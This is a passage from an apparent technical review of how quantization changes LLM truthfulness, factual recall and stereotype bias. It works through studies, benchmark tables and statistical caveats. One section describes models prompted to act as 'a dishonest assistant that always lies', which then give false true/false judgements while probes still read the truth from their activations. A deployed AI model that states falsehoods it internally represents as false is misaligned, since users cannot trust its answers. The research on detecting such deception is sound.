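Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the replies. Rath and Maliakkal let their models choose tokens with some randomness and asked each question five times. For one of their main measures, they took the items on which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer in five tries and counted how many got at least one from the quantized build. These items can only get worse, and a few would do so if the original model answered them five more times. They didn't report that control, but their 8-bit builds are a fair substitute because the rounding errors are very small. Fewer than 1% of these items changed at 8 bits, so chance explains little of the much larger changes they found at 3 bits.

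## Truthfulness and factual accuracy at low precision

A quantized model may give a false answer because rounding destroyed the fact. Or the model may still store the fact but fail to state it, perhaps because it no longer handles that form of question well. It may also store the fact but state a popular falsehood instead.

No single test separates these cases, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another. To answer a closed-book question, such as what year the Suez Canal opened, a model must both store the fact and be able to state it. To judge whether "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" is true or false, it only has to recognize the fact, and a weaker memory might be enough for that. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, can be used to check for the fact without requiring the model to answer. TruthfulQA uses questions where a common misconception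 competes with the true answer.

### Judging true and false statements

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, used all of these except closed-book questions. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights, mostly chat versions. Their 4-bit builds used AWQ and GPTQ, but only AWQ for models with 70 billion weights or more. For 2 bits, they downloaded builds made with AQLM, which replaces each group of eight weights with entries from learned codebooks. The "1x16" variant picks one entry from a codebook of 65,536, and the "2x8" variant adds two entries from codebooks of 256. Both use 16 bits per eight weights, but 2x8 has a more restricted set of options. Some of the builds were also trained further after compression, using PV-tuning, so they differ from the original models by more than rounding.

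The tests cover three dimensions, which Fu and colleagues call logical reasoning, common sense and imitative falsehoods. For logical reasoning, the model labels about 3,200 simple statements on six topics as true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India." It also labels versions with "not" and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The common-sense set has 4,450 looser claims, such as the claim that people believe bananas are one of the oldest fruits in the world. TruthfulQA tests imitative falsehoods. The table gives accuracy on the first two dimensions for three of the models.

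| Model | Build | Bits in the label | Plain | "Not" | "And" | "Or" | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 16 | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 | 77.0 |
| | AWQ | 4 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
| | GPTQ | 4 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| | AQLM-PV 1x16 | 2 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| | AQLM-PV 2x8 | 2 | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
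| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 16 | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 58.2 | 78.5 |
| | AWQ | 4 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| | GPTQ | 4 | 95.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original | 16 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
| | AWQ | 4 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| | AQLM-PV 1x16 | 2 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 75.4 |

At 4 bits, most of the scores for plain, negated and "and" statements fall by less than 3 points. The AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B is an exception, losing 18 points on "and" statements and 8 on common sense, while the GPTQ build of the same model loses almost nothing. Llama-3.1-70B loses over 4 points on common sense at 4 bits, more than the 8B model does, so larger models don't always lose fewer points.

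At 2 bits, size helps a good deal. With the 1x16 method, Llama-3.1-8B loses 12 points on plain statements and Llama-3.1-70B loses less than one. The 2x8 build of the small model does far worse, and its 49% on negated statements is what a coin toss would score. (The discussion in the paper names the 1x16 build as the one that deteriorated and 2x8 as the remedy, but the figures in its table show the opposite. The table is probably right, because the 2x8 build of Mistral-7B also collapsed on negated statements, from 86% to 53%.)

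The broken 2x8 build still scores 81% on "and" statements. Half of those are true and half false, so a build that had lost the underlying facts, or that always gave the same answer, would score about 50%. The 2x8 build must still store many facts about these cities and chemical elements, yet it misclassifies statements about the same ones when they contain "not". At least part of the failure therefore comes from how it processes the statements rather than from lost facts.

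In the "or" column of Fu and colleagues' results, the original Mistral-7B v0.3 scores 85%, and Qwen2-72B, ten times its size, scores 72%. These scores don't fully fit the conclusion they draw from that column, that small models handle "or" badly at any precision and that models of around 70 billion weights do much better.

### Honest, neutral and deceptive prompts

Fu and colleagues then put an instruction before each statement. They wrote three instructions, an honest one, a neutral one and a deceptive one ("You are a dishonest assistant that always lies"), and had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword each five times, for a total of 18 prompts. Under the honest and neutral prompts, the models' answers stayed accurate and varied little with the wording. The deceptive prompts made accuracy vary widely and often turned correct answers into false ones.

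This result, the one behind the paper's title, shows that language models lie when told to, but not that quantization makes them more likely to. Fu and colleagues report that the deceptive prompts worked on the full-precision models as well as at 4 and 2 bits, and they leave the effect of quantization itself on susceptibility to later work. They nonetheless called quantized models "very susceptible" to misleading prompts in the preprint's abstract, and changed this to "more susceptible" in the published version.

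Lying on request is a form of instruction following, so a quantized model that had become worse at following instructions might fail to follow an order to lie and would then look more truthful than the original. A fairer test of resistance would hint at the falsehood without ordering the model to state it, as in "Some people believe that the canal opened in 1915. What do you think?" Fu and colleagues suggest prompts of this type for future work.

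### What the probes found

Fu and colleagues tested whether the model represents the truth even when its answer is false. They recorded the activations at each layer, at the last token before the model outputs "True" or "False". They then trained a linear classifier on the activations for five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth. A classifier that had only learned facts about cities would fail on Spanish vocabulary, so success on a new topic suggests that the activations distinguish true from false statements in a similar way across topics.

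For both the original Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ build, the probe's accuracy rose steeply from the early layers to the middle ones, then levelled off near 100%. Accuracy was almost the same under the deceptive prompts as under an honest one, so the probe could still recover the truth from either model's layers when the model gave false answers.

There is much less evidence for 2-bit builds, because the layer-by-layer accuracy results cover only the original and the AWQ build. The 2x8 build would be a more informative test because it gets many of the plain statements wrong. The 4-bit build classifies 95% of them correctly without a deceptive prompt, so it would be surprising if a probe couldn't separate true statements from false ones. A second measure, which compares the distance between the true and false groups with the spread inside each, was highest for the original models. The probe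 could still separate the groups after quantization, but quantization seems to have moved them closer together.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Every statement already contains the fact being tested, so the results are about recognition and don't show whether the model could produce the fact on its own.

### Recalling facts without a prompt to recognize

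In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested recall directly in versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, a widely used library that needs no calibration data. The models had to supply the missing part of a known relation, such as a person's mother or the continent a landmark is on.

The 8-bit builds recalled about as much as the originals. The 4-bit builds consistently recalled less, and within the Qwen family the smaller model lost more. Losses were also larger for relations the original model had only partly learned. Of the three methods, bitsandbytes preserved recall best. A few builds did slightly better than the original on some measures.

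Wang and colleagues also tested two-step questions. To name the capital of the country where the Suez Canal lies, a model has to identify Egypt and then Cairo. Quantization reduced accuracy on the first step by as much as 30%, but on the second by only about 4% on average. The 30% figure is the worst case, and average losses were much smaller (0.8% for Qwen2.5-7B). Wang and colleagues consider the overall damage acceptable, which is reasonable for the average, but some users' questions may fall under the worst case.

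The paper then examined where in the model recall was lost. It scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer, took the 300 highest-scoring neurons in the feed-forward layers of the original model, and counted how many neurons in each quantized version still reached the same level. Fewer did, especially in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss was mostly in the final two layers. In Llama-3-8B, it came somewhat earlier and the final layers contributed more than before, so the paper's general conclusion that quantization mainly affects the last layers fits Qwen better than Llama. The analysis also used four relations chosen because recall of them had dropped noticeably, so it describes what a loss looks like where one occurs. It can't distinguish a fact that has been erased from one that has become too weak to outrank other answers.

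Limited storage is a theoretical reason to expect quantization to degrade some facts. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) considers a learner that must store what it has seen in a fixed number of bits. Storing $M$ unrelated facts exactly, each with $K$ possible answers, takes at least $M \log_2 K$ bits. With fewer bits, the learner has to store some facts only approximately, and it will make mistakes about things it did learn. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the storage of an 8-billion-weight model from 128 billion bits to 32 billion. The bound doesn't imply that this cut must cause errors, since the original model may not have been using most of its bits for facts, and the small losses at 4 bits suggest that it wasn't. The bound also doesn't show which facts rounding will damage.

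### Whether rare facts go first

The clearest evidence comes from quantizing activations rather than weights. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded activations to 4 bits in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of about 2 to 4 billion weights. They asked the models 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while the number of correct answers fell by 10 to 23%. On CoQA, where the model can read a short passage containing the answer, the drop was at most 6%.

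After quantization, each model lost three to seventeen times as many correct answers as it gained, and different rounding methods caused mostly the same losses. Sathyanarayanan and Xu estimated how obscure a fact was by checking whether the other three models got it right at full precision. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the others got right as one that they all got right.

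These percentages come from rounding activations, not weights, so they don't carry over to an ordinary 4-bit build, though the pattern may well. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size, the noise removed the same kind of fact. Rounding the weights also disturbs the activations, so it should remove rare facts too, though how many depends on the size of the disturbance. Their conclusions held when they also quantized the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ.

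Two further papers studied models that keep part of their knowledge in large lookup tables, separate from the ordinary weights. Both used PopQA, a set of questions that includes a measure of each subject's popularity. In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 on the most popular when it read the table at only 1 bit. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost most on the second-least-popular quarter (3.7 points, against 3.0 on the least popular), but it also lost least on the most popular subjects. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) reports that a 2-bit table changed DeepSeek's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point over 40 tasks taken together. On PopQA, however, a Qwen model's new errors were more often about rarer subjects. An average over many tasks can easily hide this pattern, because most of the tasks don't depend on rare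 facts.

So models at low precision probably lose rare facts first, although the only direct evidence for weight quantization is Wang and colleagues' finding about partly mastered relations, and a relation can be hard for a model without being obscure. The best check would be to test ordinary 4-, 3- and 2-bit builds on PopQA and split the accuracy losses by popularity.

Hallucination, or confidently making something up, differs from forgetting, because a model that has lost a fact can still admit it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 12B made with quantization-aware training, which prepares a model for rounding while it is still learning. When the task put load on the model's memory of the conversation, this version had 2.6 times the standard version's odds of one kind of hallucination, but the two did not differ in another experiment. Because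 ordinary quantized builds don't get this training and the task wasn't closed-book, the results are weak evidence of how often those builds invent facts.

### TruthfulQA from 8 bits down to 2

Kurt measured TruthfulQA on 13 builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all made from the same original model with the same llama.cpp tool. The table shows the results for some of these builds alongside their scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems. Bits per weight are calculated from the file sizes. "Written" is an automatic score for written TruthfulQA answers. It counts an answer as right if its wording overlaps more with the true reference answers than with the false ones.

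| Build | Bits per weight | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | TruthfulQA written | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 39.5 | 54.8 | 46.3 | 63.5 | 77.6 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 54.8 | 46.0 | 63.4 | 77.5 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 | 47.9 | 63.2 | 78.2 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 38.6 | 54.5 | 43.8 | 62.8 | 78.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 37.5 | 54.5 | 47.1 | 62.4 | 77.4 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 38.3 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 62.2 | 75.7 |
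| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 39.5 | 54.6 | 43.6 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 37.0 | 54.1 | 47.4 | 59.3 | 68.3 |

MC2 falls by only 0.7 points between the original and the smallest build, while MMLU falls by 4.2 and GSM8K by 9.3. The standard error of each TruthfulQA score is about 1.7 points, so none of the changes in MC1 or MC2 is distinguishable from chance by the unpaired formula. The falls in MMLU and GSM8K are five or more standard errors. The builds with the highest and lowest MC2 of all 13 (Q4_1, at 55.0, and Q4_0) are both 4-bit, which also suggests that most of the variation is noise.

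There may be a small real drop in MC1 at 4 bits. All four of Kurt's 4-bit builds score lower than the original, by 1.0 to 2.1 points. The four 4-bit builds that Fu and colleagues ran on TruthfulQA, two of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Llama-2-13B, also score lower than their originals, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. These eight drops are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because builds of the same model share a baseline. If an original model got a few answers right by luck, all of its builds would look slightly worse.

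Baseline scores depend on how researchers ask the questions. Fu and colleagues report an MC2 score of 58.7 for the original Llama-3.1-8B, while Kurt reports 54.8. This difference is larger than the effect of 4-bit quantization in either study, so a quantized model should be compared only with the original tested in the same way.

Kurt's ladder stops at 3.6 bits per weight, and the large drops happen below that. The best-known early result is from Jin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models*, who quantized Qwen-Chat models to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. With 2-bit GPTQ, MC1 fell from 38% to 30% for the 7B model, from 39% to 29% for the 14B and from 43% to 28% for the 72B. (They marked the first and last of these as statistically significant. The missing mark on the 14B is probably an oversight, since a drop of 10 points on 817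 questions is over four standard errors.)

The drop in these builds' truthfulness was part of a general collapse, so it would be misleading to describe it as a loss of resistance to myths. The builds wrote incoherent text, scored about 24% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and solved between 4% and 13% of the GSM8K problems. The 7B model's perplexity on one standard text rose from 9 to over 120,000.

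With SpQR, a method that keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits, Jin and colleagues got "2-bit" scores of 36%, 39% and 41%, close to the originals. But about 11% of the weights in those builds stayed at 16 bits. Even before counting any scales, that brings the average to about 3.6 bits per weight, the same as Kurt's smallest build. The SpQR scores therefore don't show that models stay truthful at 2 bits per weight.

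Fu and colleagues' AQLM builds are a better test, and they show that newer methods can avoid the collapse but still lower scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 1x16 build lowers MC1 from 38.6 to 31.9 and MC2 from 58.7 to 51.7, and the 2x8 build is slightly worse on both. Fu and colleagues recovered part of this loss with DoLa, a decoding method that compares the last layer's predictions with those of earlier layers and favours tokens whose probability rose. When both models use DoLa, the MC2 gap between the original and the 1x16 build shrinks from 7.0 to 2.1 points. However, the gap in the share of truthful written answers grows from 0.4 to 3.3 points, because DoLa helps the original more.

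### How a score can stay flat while the model gets worse

It is tempting to conclude from Kurt's table that truthfulness withstands quantization better than knowledge and reasoning do. But the tests have different floors. Suppose that damage makes a build answer a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the items at random and leaves the others alone. If the original scores $s$ and random guessing scores $g$, the build's score will be

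$$s' = (1-\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon g,$$

which is a fall of $\varepsilon(s - g)$. The closer the original already is to guessing, the less it has to lose. MC1 items mostly have four or five options, so guessing scores about 23%, and the original Llama is only 16 or 17 points above that. On GSM8K, where guessing gets nothing, it has 78 points to lose.

The 4.2-point fall in MMLU for Q3_K_S corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.11. The next table applies the same value to the other tests.

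| Test | Original score | Guessing | Expected fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.5 | 25 | 4.2 (fitted) | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 0 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 39.5 | 23 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 72.5 | 25 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

TruthfulQA's MC1 score fell at least as much as one would expect if truthfulness had suffered as much as knowledge and arithmetic. The calculation is crude, and it overestimates the loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, which does seem to have been spared. MC1 shows no sign that truthfulness was similarly protected, but it is too noisy to support a stronger conclusion.

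The size of a drop in MC1 also doesn't show whether a model can still write a sentence. Jin and colleagues' 2-bit Qwen-7B, which could not, lost 8 points on MC1, while Fu and colleagues' 1x16 Llama, which could still judge 85% of plain statements correctly, lost almost 7.

Another reason is that the multiple-choice scores depend only on how the reference answers compare with one another. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.006 to the true answer and 0.004 to the myth. MC1 counts the item as right, and MC2 is 0.006/0.010 = 0.60. If a quantized build assigns 0.0006 and 0.0004, both scores stay the same, although the build is ten times less likely to give the true answer in those words. Much of the lost probability may have gone to other true wordings or to nonsense, and neither score distinguishes between these cases. A build that assigns less probability to both answers could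 even score higher, if the myth's probability falls by a larger factor.

Written answers avoid this problem but have others. In Fu and colleagues' test, the 2-bit (1x16) build of Llama-3.1-8B gave truthful answers about as often as the original (59.7% against 60.1%), even though its multiple-choice scores, MC1 and MC2, had each fallen by about 7 points. The share of its answers that GPT-4o judged informative rose from 27% to 44%. Fu and colleagues multiply the truthful and informative percentages to get an overall score, so the 2-bit build scores far higher than the original (26.4 against 16.5).

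The prompt probably explains most of this. It tells the model to reply "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative, unless it is completely certain. The original seems to have followed this instruction much of the time, and the 2-bit build less often. If so, the 2-bit build scored better because it understood the instruction less well or was certain when it shouldn't have been. TruthfulQA also used a different measure, the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. Multiplying the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones gives that share only if truthfulness and informativeness are unrelated, and here declining to comment links them.

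The automatic wording score is no more reliable. Kurt's Q4_0 build has the lowest MC2 of all the builds but the highest wording score for its written answers, 6.6 points above the original model's. Either quantization made the model better at writing true answers and worse at preferring them, or the wording score reflects something other than truth, such as style. With 13 builds to compare, part of the gain could also be chance.

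This evidence doesn't prove that truthfulness declines at 4 bits, and any loss is likely to be small for a model of 8 billion weights or more, unless the build is bad, like the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B. But the flat scores don't support the stronger claim that truthfulness is stable while other abilities decline. To test that claim, a study would have to count how many TruthfulQA answers flip in each direction, have a judge with reference answers label written replies as true, false or declined, and ask closed-book questions about obscure subjects. If a build did worse on the obscure questions but held steady on TruthfulQA, that would be good evidence that it had forgotten facts without becoming more inclined to repeat myths.

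## Stereotype bias in multiple-choice and likelihood tests

Early studies disagreed about whether quantization makes models more or less biased. Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, rounded BERT and RoBERTa to 8 bits. Both are encoder models, which fill in missing words rather than write replies. Most CrowS-Pairs scores moved towards the ideal of 50 (RoBERTa-base went from 60 to 54 on gender), but BERT-large moved away from it on race, from 60 to 63. Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*, tested similar models and warned that compression can make fairness worse, depending on the model and the method. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, tested models that write text, Llama-2 and Tülu-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, and concluded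 that 8-bit and 4-bit quantization mostly left bias unchanged. Larger studies of newer chat models have since found some support for each of these views.

### BBQ from 8 bits down to 3

Rath and Maliakkal made 8-, 6-, 4- and 3-bit builds of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. They used MLX with groups of 64, so their "3-bit" builds take about 3.5 bits per weight. All their BBQ questions had ambiguous contexts, where "unknown" is the only right answer. The table covers the items on which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer in five tries. It shows on how many of these items each build gave at least one stereotyped answer, and how much the build's perplexity rose.

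| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit | Perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |

More quantization did more harm, and for all three models most of the change came between 4 bits and 3. Rath and Maliakkal call this increase a dose-response relationship, but they fit a regression in which every bit removed has the same effect.

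On the items that changed, the quantized models gave stereotyped answers most of the time, although one stereotyped answer in five was enough for an item to count. Over all the previously clean items, 3-bit Phi gave a stereotyped answer 19.5% of the time. Only 21.1% of those items had changed, so it must have chosen the stereotype more than nine times in ten on the changed ones. The same calculation gives about nine in ten for Mistral and Qwen.

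Perplexity is a poor guide to which models will start giving stereotyped answers. At 3 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose the least, but its share of newly stereotyped items was almost three times Qwen's. The paper's abstract overstates the point by giving the rise in perplexity at 4 bits as under 3% for every model, while its table gives 2.8 to 10.5%. At 3 bits, however, perplexity does clearly reveal the damage to Phi.

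### Where the "unknown" answers went

Averaged over the three models, the share of valid answers that were "unknown" fell from 76.4% to 63.1% at 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal report this 13.3-point drop as a decline of 17.4%, which is relative to the starting figure. Stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, with the largest increase (9.8 points) on questions about socioeconomic status. Phi accounts for about two thirds of the average rise.

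The paper doesn't give the share of answers that named the person who doesn't fit the stereotype. But there are only three options, so that share must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. The lost "unknown" answers therefore split almost evenly between the two people. BBQ's own bias score, which subtracts one kind of wrong answer from the other, would be about 0.11 before and after.

This matters for Rath and Maliakkal's argument that quantization wears away a trained habit of withholding judgement, and that the model then falls back on the stereotypes in its pretraining text. If it fell back on them as strongly as before, about three quarters of the lost answers should have gone to the stereotyped person, because the original models chose that person in about three quarters of the answers that named someone. If the damage made some answers random, more of the lost answers should have gone to the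 other person, who started from a lower share. The table compares both predictions with the results.

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped person | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 76.4% | 17.5% | 6.1% |
| 3-bit builds | 63.1% | 24.2% | 12.7% |
| Prediction if the original lean persists | 63.1% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
| Prediction if some answers become random | 63.1% | 22.4% | 14.5% |

The real figures lie between the two, somewhat closer to random damage. Some of the new answers probably reflect stereotypes, but many look like guesses. The figures are averages over three quite different models, so one of them could fit the stereotype explanation much better than the others.

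On items that the original models had already answered with a stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71% at 3 bits, which is also evidence against a simple return of old prejudices. Rath and Maliakkal mention the fall, but elsewhere they present the large effect on these items (an average Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions, of 0.742) as evidence that quantization amplifies latent bias. A fall from 96% to 71% gives an *h* of about 0.73, so the large effect is almost certainly this decrease. By a rough calculation, newly stereotyped items added about 11 points to the overall rate of stereotyped answers and items that improved subtracted about 4, for a net rise of nearly 7.

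Rath and Maliakkal didn't run two tests that would help explain the loss of "unknown" answers. They left out the disambiguated questions, on which a build that could no longer read the context would also do badly. They also didn't test the models before post-training, so it is an assumption that post-training taught them to answer "unknown" and that quantization undid this. The assumption is plausible for these models but not for all models. Xu and colleagues found that Tülu-2-13B, an instruction-trained version of Llama-2-13B, produced almost no toxic text but had a slightly higher bias score than Llama-2-13B on disambiguated BBQ questions (8.4 against 7.2).

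### Flips that cancel out

Hua and colleagues, who first published their study as *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested many more models but no build below 4 bits. They made or downloaded five builds of each of ten chat models, which ranged from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-14B and included several from the Llama and Mistral families. One build was 8-bit, made by rounding to nearest. The other four were 4-bit, one each made with rounding to nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, and SmoothQuant followed by rounding. The models answered about 86,000 questions from 13 datasets, nine of which offer fixed answer options.

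Most average bias scores did not change significantly. Permutation tests found a significant change in 17.8% of the comparisons, or 11.4% after correcting for the number of tests, and scores rose about as often as they fell. There were hardly any significant changes on BBQ and StereoSet. About 2% of the averages changed at 8 bits, compared with 9 to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. Model size didn't predict how often the averages changed. Qwen2-7B had one of the lowest rates, at 2%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, which are about as large, had 7% and 9%.

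Individual answers were much less stable. On FMT10K, 21% of answers changed between biased and unbiased while the average stayed steady, though some of these apparent changes may be errors by the judge, LLaMA Guard. On BBQ and a word-association test, which need no judge, 13 to 14% of answers changed.

The next table shows how this happens on BBQ. Hua and colleagues report the total share of flipped answers and the net change for various social groups, and the two middle columns are calculated from those figures.

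| Group | Builds | Questions | Became biased | Stopped being biased | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | All 50 | 732 | 8.9% | 7.2% | +1.6 |
| Short people | All 50 | 64 | 4.1% | 5.2% | −1.1 |
| Short people | Qwen2.5-14B, all five | 64 | 7.8% | 18.1% | −10.3 |
| Nigerians | Qwen2.5-14B, all five | 40 | 19.0% | 8.0% | +11.0 |
| Men | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4-bit rounding to nearest | 732 | 28.8% | 10.2% | +18.6 |

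In the first row, 16% of the answers flipped, but the average moved by less than 2 points. In the Qwen2.5-14B rows, the changes cancel differently, because the model becomes less biased about one group and more biased about another.

Under this study's scoring, the models almost never choose "unknown", so nearly every changed answer on BBQ switches from one person to the other. If a model picked the short person without evidence before quantization and picks the tall one afterward, it counts as having "stopped being biased", but its answer is still wrong.

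Hua and colleagues report gaps of up to 33 percentage points between groups within the same model, but that figure compares short people in Qwen2.5-14B (−14.1) with men in Qwen2.5-0.5B (+18.6). Within Qwen2.5-14B, the rows above give a gap of about 21 points. That is still large, but the paper lists these groups because their results were the most extreme, and with only 40 or 64 questions each, some groups would look extreme by chance. The result for men in Qwen2.5-0.5B is much more reliable because it is based on 732 questions. The figure for women in the same build was almost as high (+17.0), so this build became more biased about gender generally.

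### Which answers flip

The best predictor of a flip was how uncertain the original model had been. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by normalized entropy. If $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ out of $K$, scaled so that the options add up to 1, this is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all the options are equally likely. On StereoSet, 11% of the answers with an entropy above 0.66 changed after quantization, compared with 2% of those between 0.33 and 0.66 and 1% of those below. On BBQ, the figures were 21%, 12% and 6%.

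The entropy bands help explain the 12% for BBQ. When a model gives "unknown" almost no probability and splits the rest equally between the two people, the normalized entropy is $\ln 2/\ln 3 = 0.63$, which falls in the middle band. Many of the "medium" answers on BBQ were therefore near-even splits between two people.

SocialStigmaQA, which asks for decisions about people with a stigmatized condition or history, is at the other extreme. The models were almost certain of the right answer, "can't tell", and fewer than 1% of their answers changed. A tendency to withhold judgement can therefore survive 4-bit quantization very well when the original model is very confident in that answer.

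To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on BBQ questions, once to make it more certain of its answers and once to make it less certain, and then rounded the resulting models' weights to 4 bits. The less certain models flipped more. They consider this strong evidence of a causal link, but acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have changed the model in other ways.

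### Likelihood scores that drift towards 50

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured bias in several ways on the same versions of each model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from models in those families, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They made seven quantized versions of each: AWQ at 3, 4 and 8 bits, GPTQ at 4 and 8 bits, and SmoothQuant with 8-bit activations and either 4- or 8-bit weights. Nine of the 13 benchmarks measure stereotypes, fairness, toxicity or sentiment, and the other four are MMLU and three mathematics competitions.

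RedditBias works much like CrowS-Pairs. With 3-bit AWQ, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 72.2% to 61.7% for R1-Distill-Llama and from 73.4% to 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell by less than 3 points for the two Qwen-based models. The paper's text puts the reductions at no more than 5%, which doesn't match its table. Taken at face value, the table's results mean that quantization made the Llama-based models less biased.

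Marcuzzi and colleagues reject this reading. They found that stronger quantization lowered the probability of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences alike, and concluded that the models had become more uncertain, not less biased. This is probably right but incomplete, because an equal fall in both probabilities would leave every preference as it was. To change the score, rounding has to affect the two sentences in a pair differently, so that some preferences switch. If a proportion $f$ of the pairs on each side switches, a score of $s$ becomes

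$$s' = (1-f)s + f(100-s).$$

With $f = 0.24$, a score of 72.2 falls to about 61.5, which is close to what happened to R1-Distill-Llama. The drop doesn't require any prejudice to weaken. The model starts with more stereotyped than anti-stereotyped preferences, so random switching affects more of the stereotyped ones and brings the score closer to 50. Randomness doesn't explain everything, however, because Marcuzzi and colleagues also report that the average gap between the two sentences sometimes reversed to favour the anti-stereotyped one.

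The same drift could explain much of what Gonçalves and Strubell found in 2023. They described quantization as a regularizer, meaning that it smooths away some of what a model has learned, and suggested it as a practical way to reduce bias. Some of their largest improvements were on religion, where the percentages are consistent with a set of only 105 sentence pairs. BERT-base's religion score fell from 62.9% to 46.7%, a net change of 17 pairs. They also tested Pythia, a family of text-generating models with copies saved throughout training, and compared the best copy at each precision. For the largest Pythia model, the best full-precision copy came from step 129,000 and the best 8-bit copy from step 21,000. Bias tended to grow with training, so the 8-bit copy may be less biased partly because it had trained for less time.

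### Bias in the answers the models wrote

For BBQ, Marcuzzi and colleagues had the models reason step by step and then write their choice. The table gives the results for AWQ. The bias scores are for ambiguous contexts and are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | No answer, 3-bit | MMLU, original and 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 21.9% | 63.1, 42.6 |
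| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.0% | 79.7, 74.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 23.1% | 70.4, 60.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1% | 86.0, 83.5 |

The Llama-3.1-8B result is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that quantization can increase bias. Random guessing can't explain the increase, because it doesn't change the bias score. Missing answers can't explain it either, because even if the 22% of items the 3-bit build didn't answer, which the score excludes, were all counted as "unknown", the score would be about 10, still well over twice the original.

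But the build was also badly damaged in general, losing 20 points on MMLU, far more than the other three. Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 5, showed no change in bias. General damage doesn't reliably predict bias, though. The 3-bit R1-Distill-Llama lost 10 points on MMLU and failed to answer almost a quarter of the BBQ items, but its bias score rose by only about 1. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B with SmoothQuant to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations lowered its MMLU score by almost 16 points and also lowered its bias score, to 2.3.

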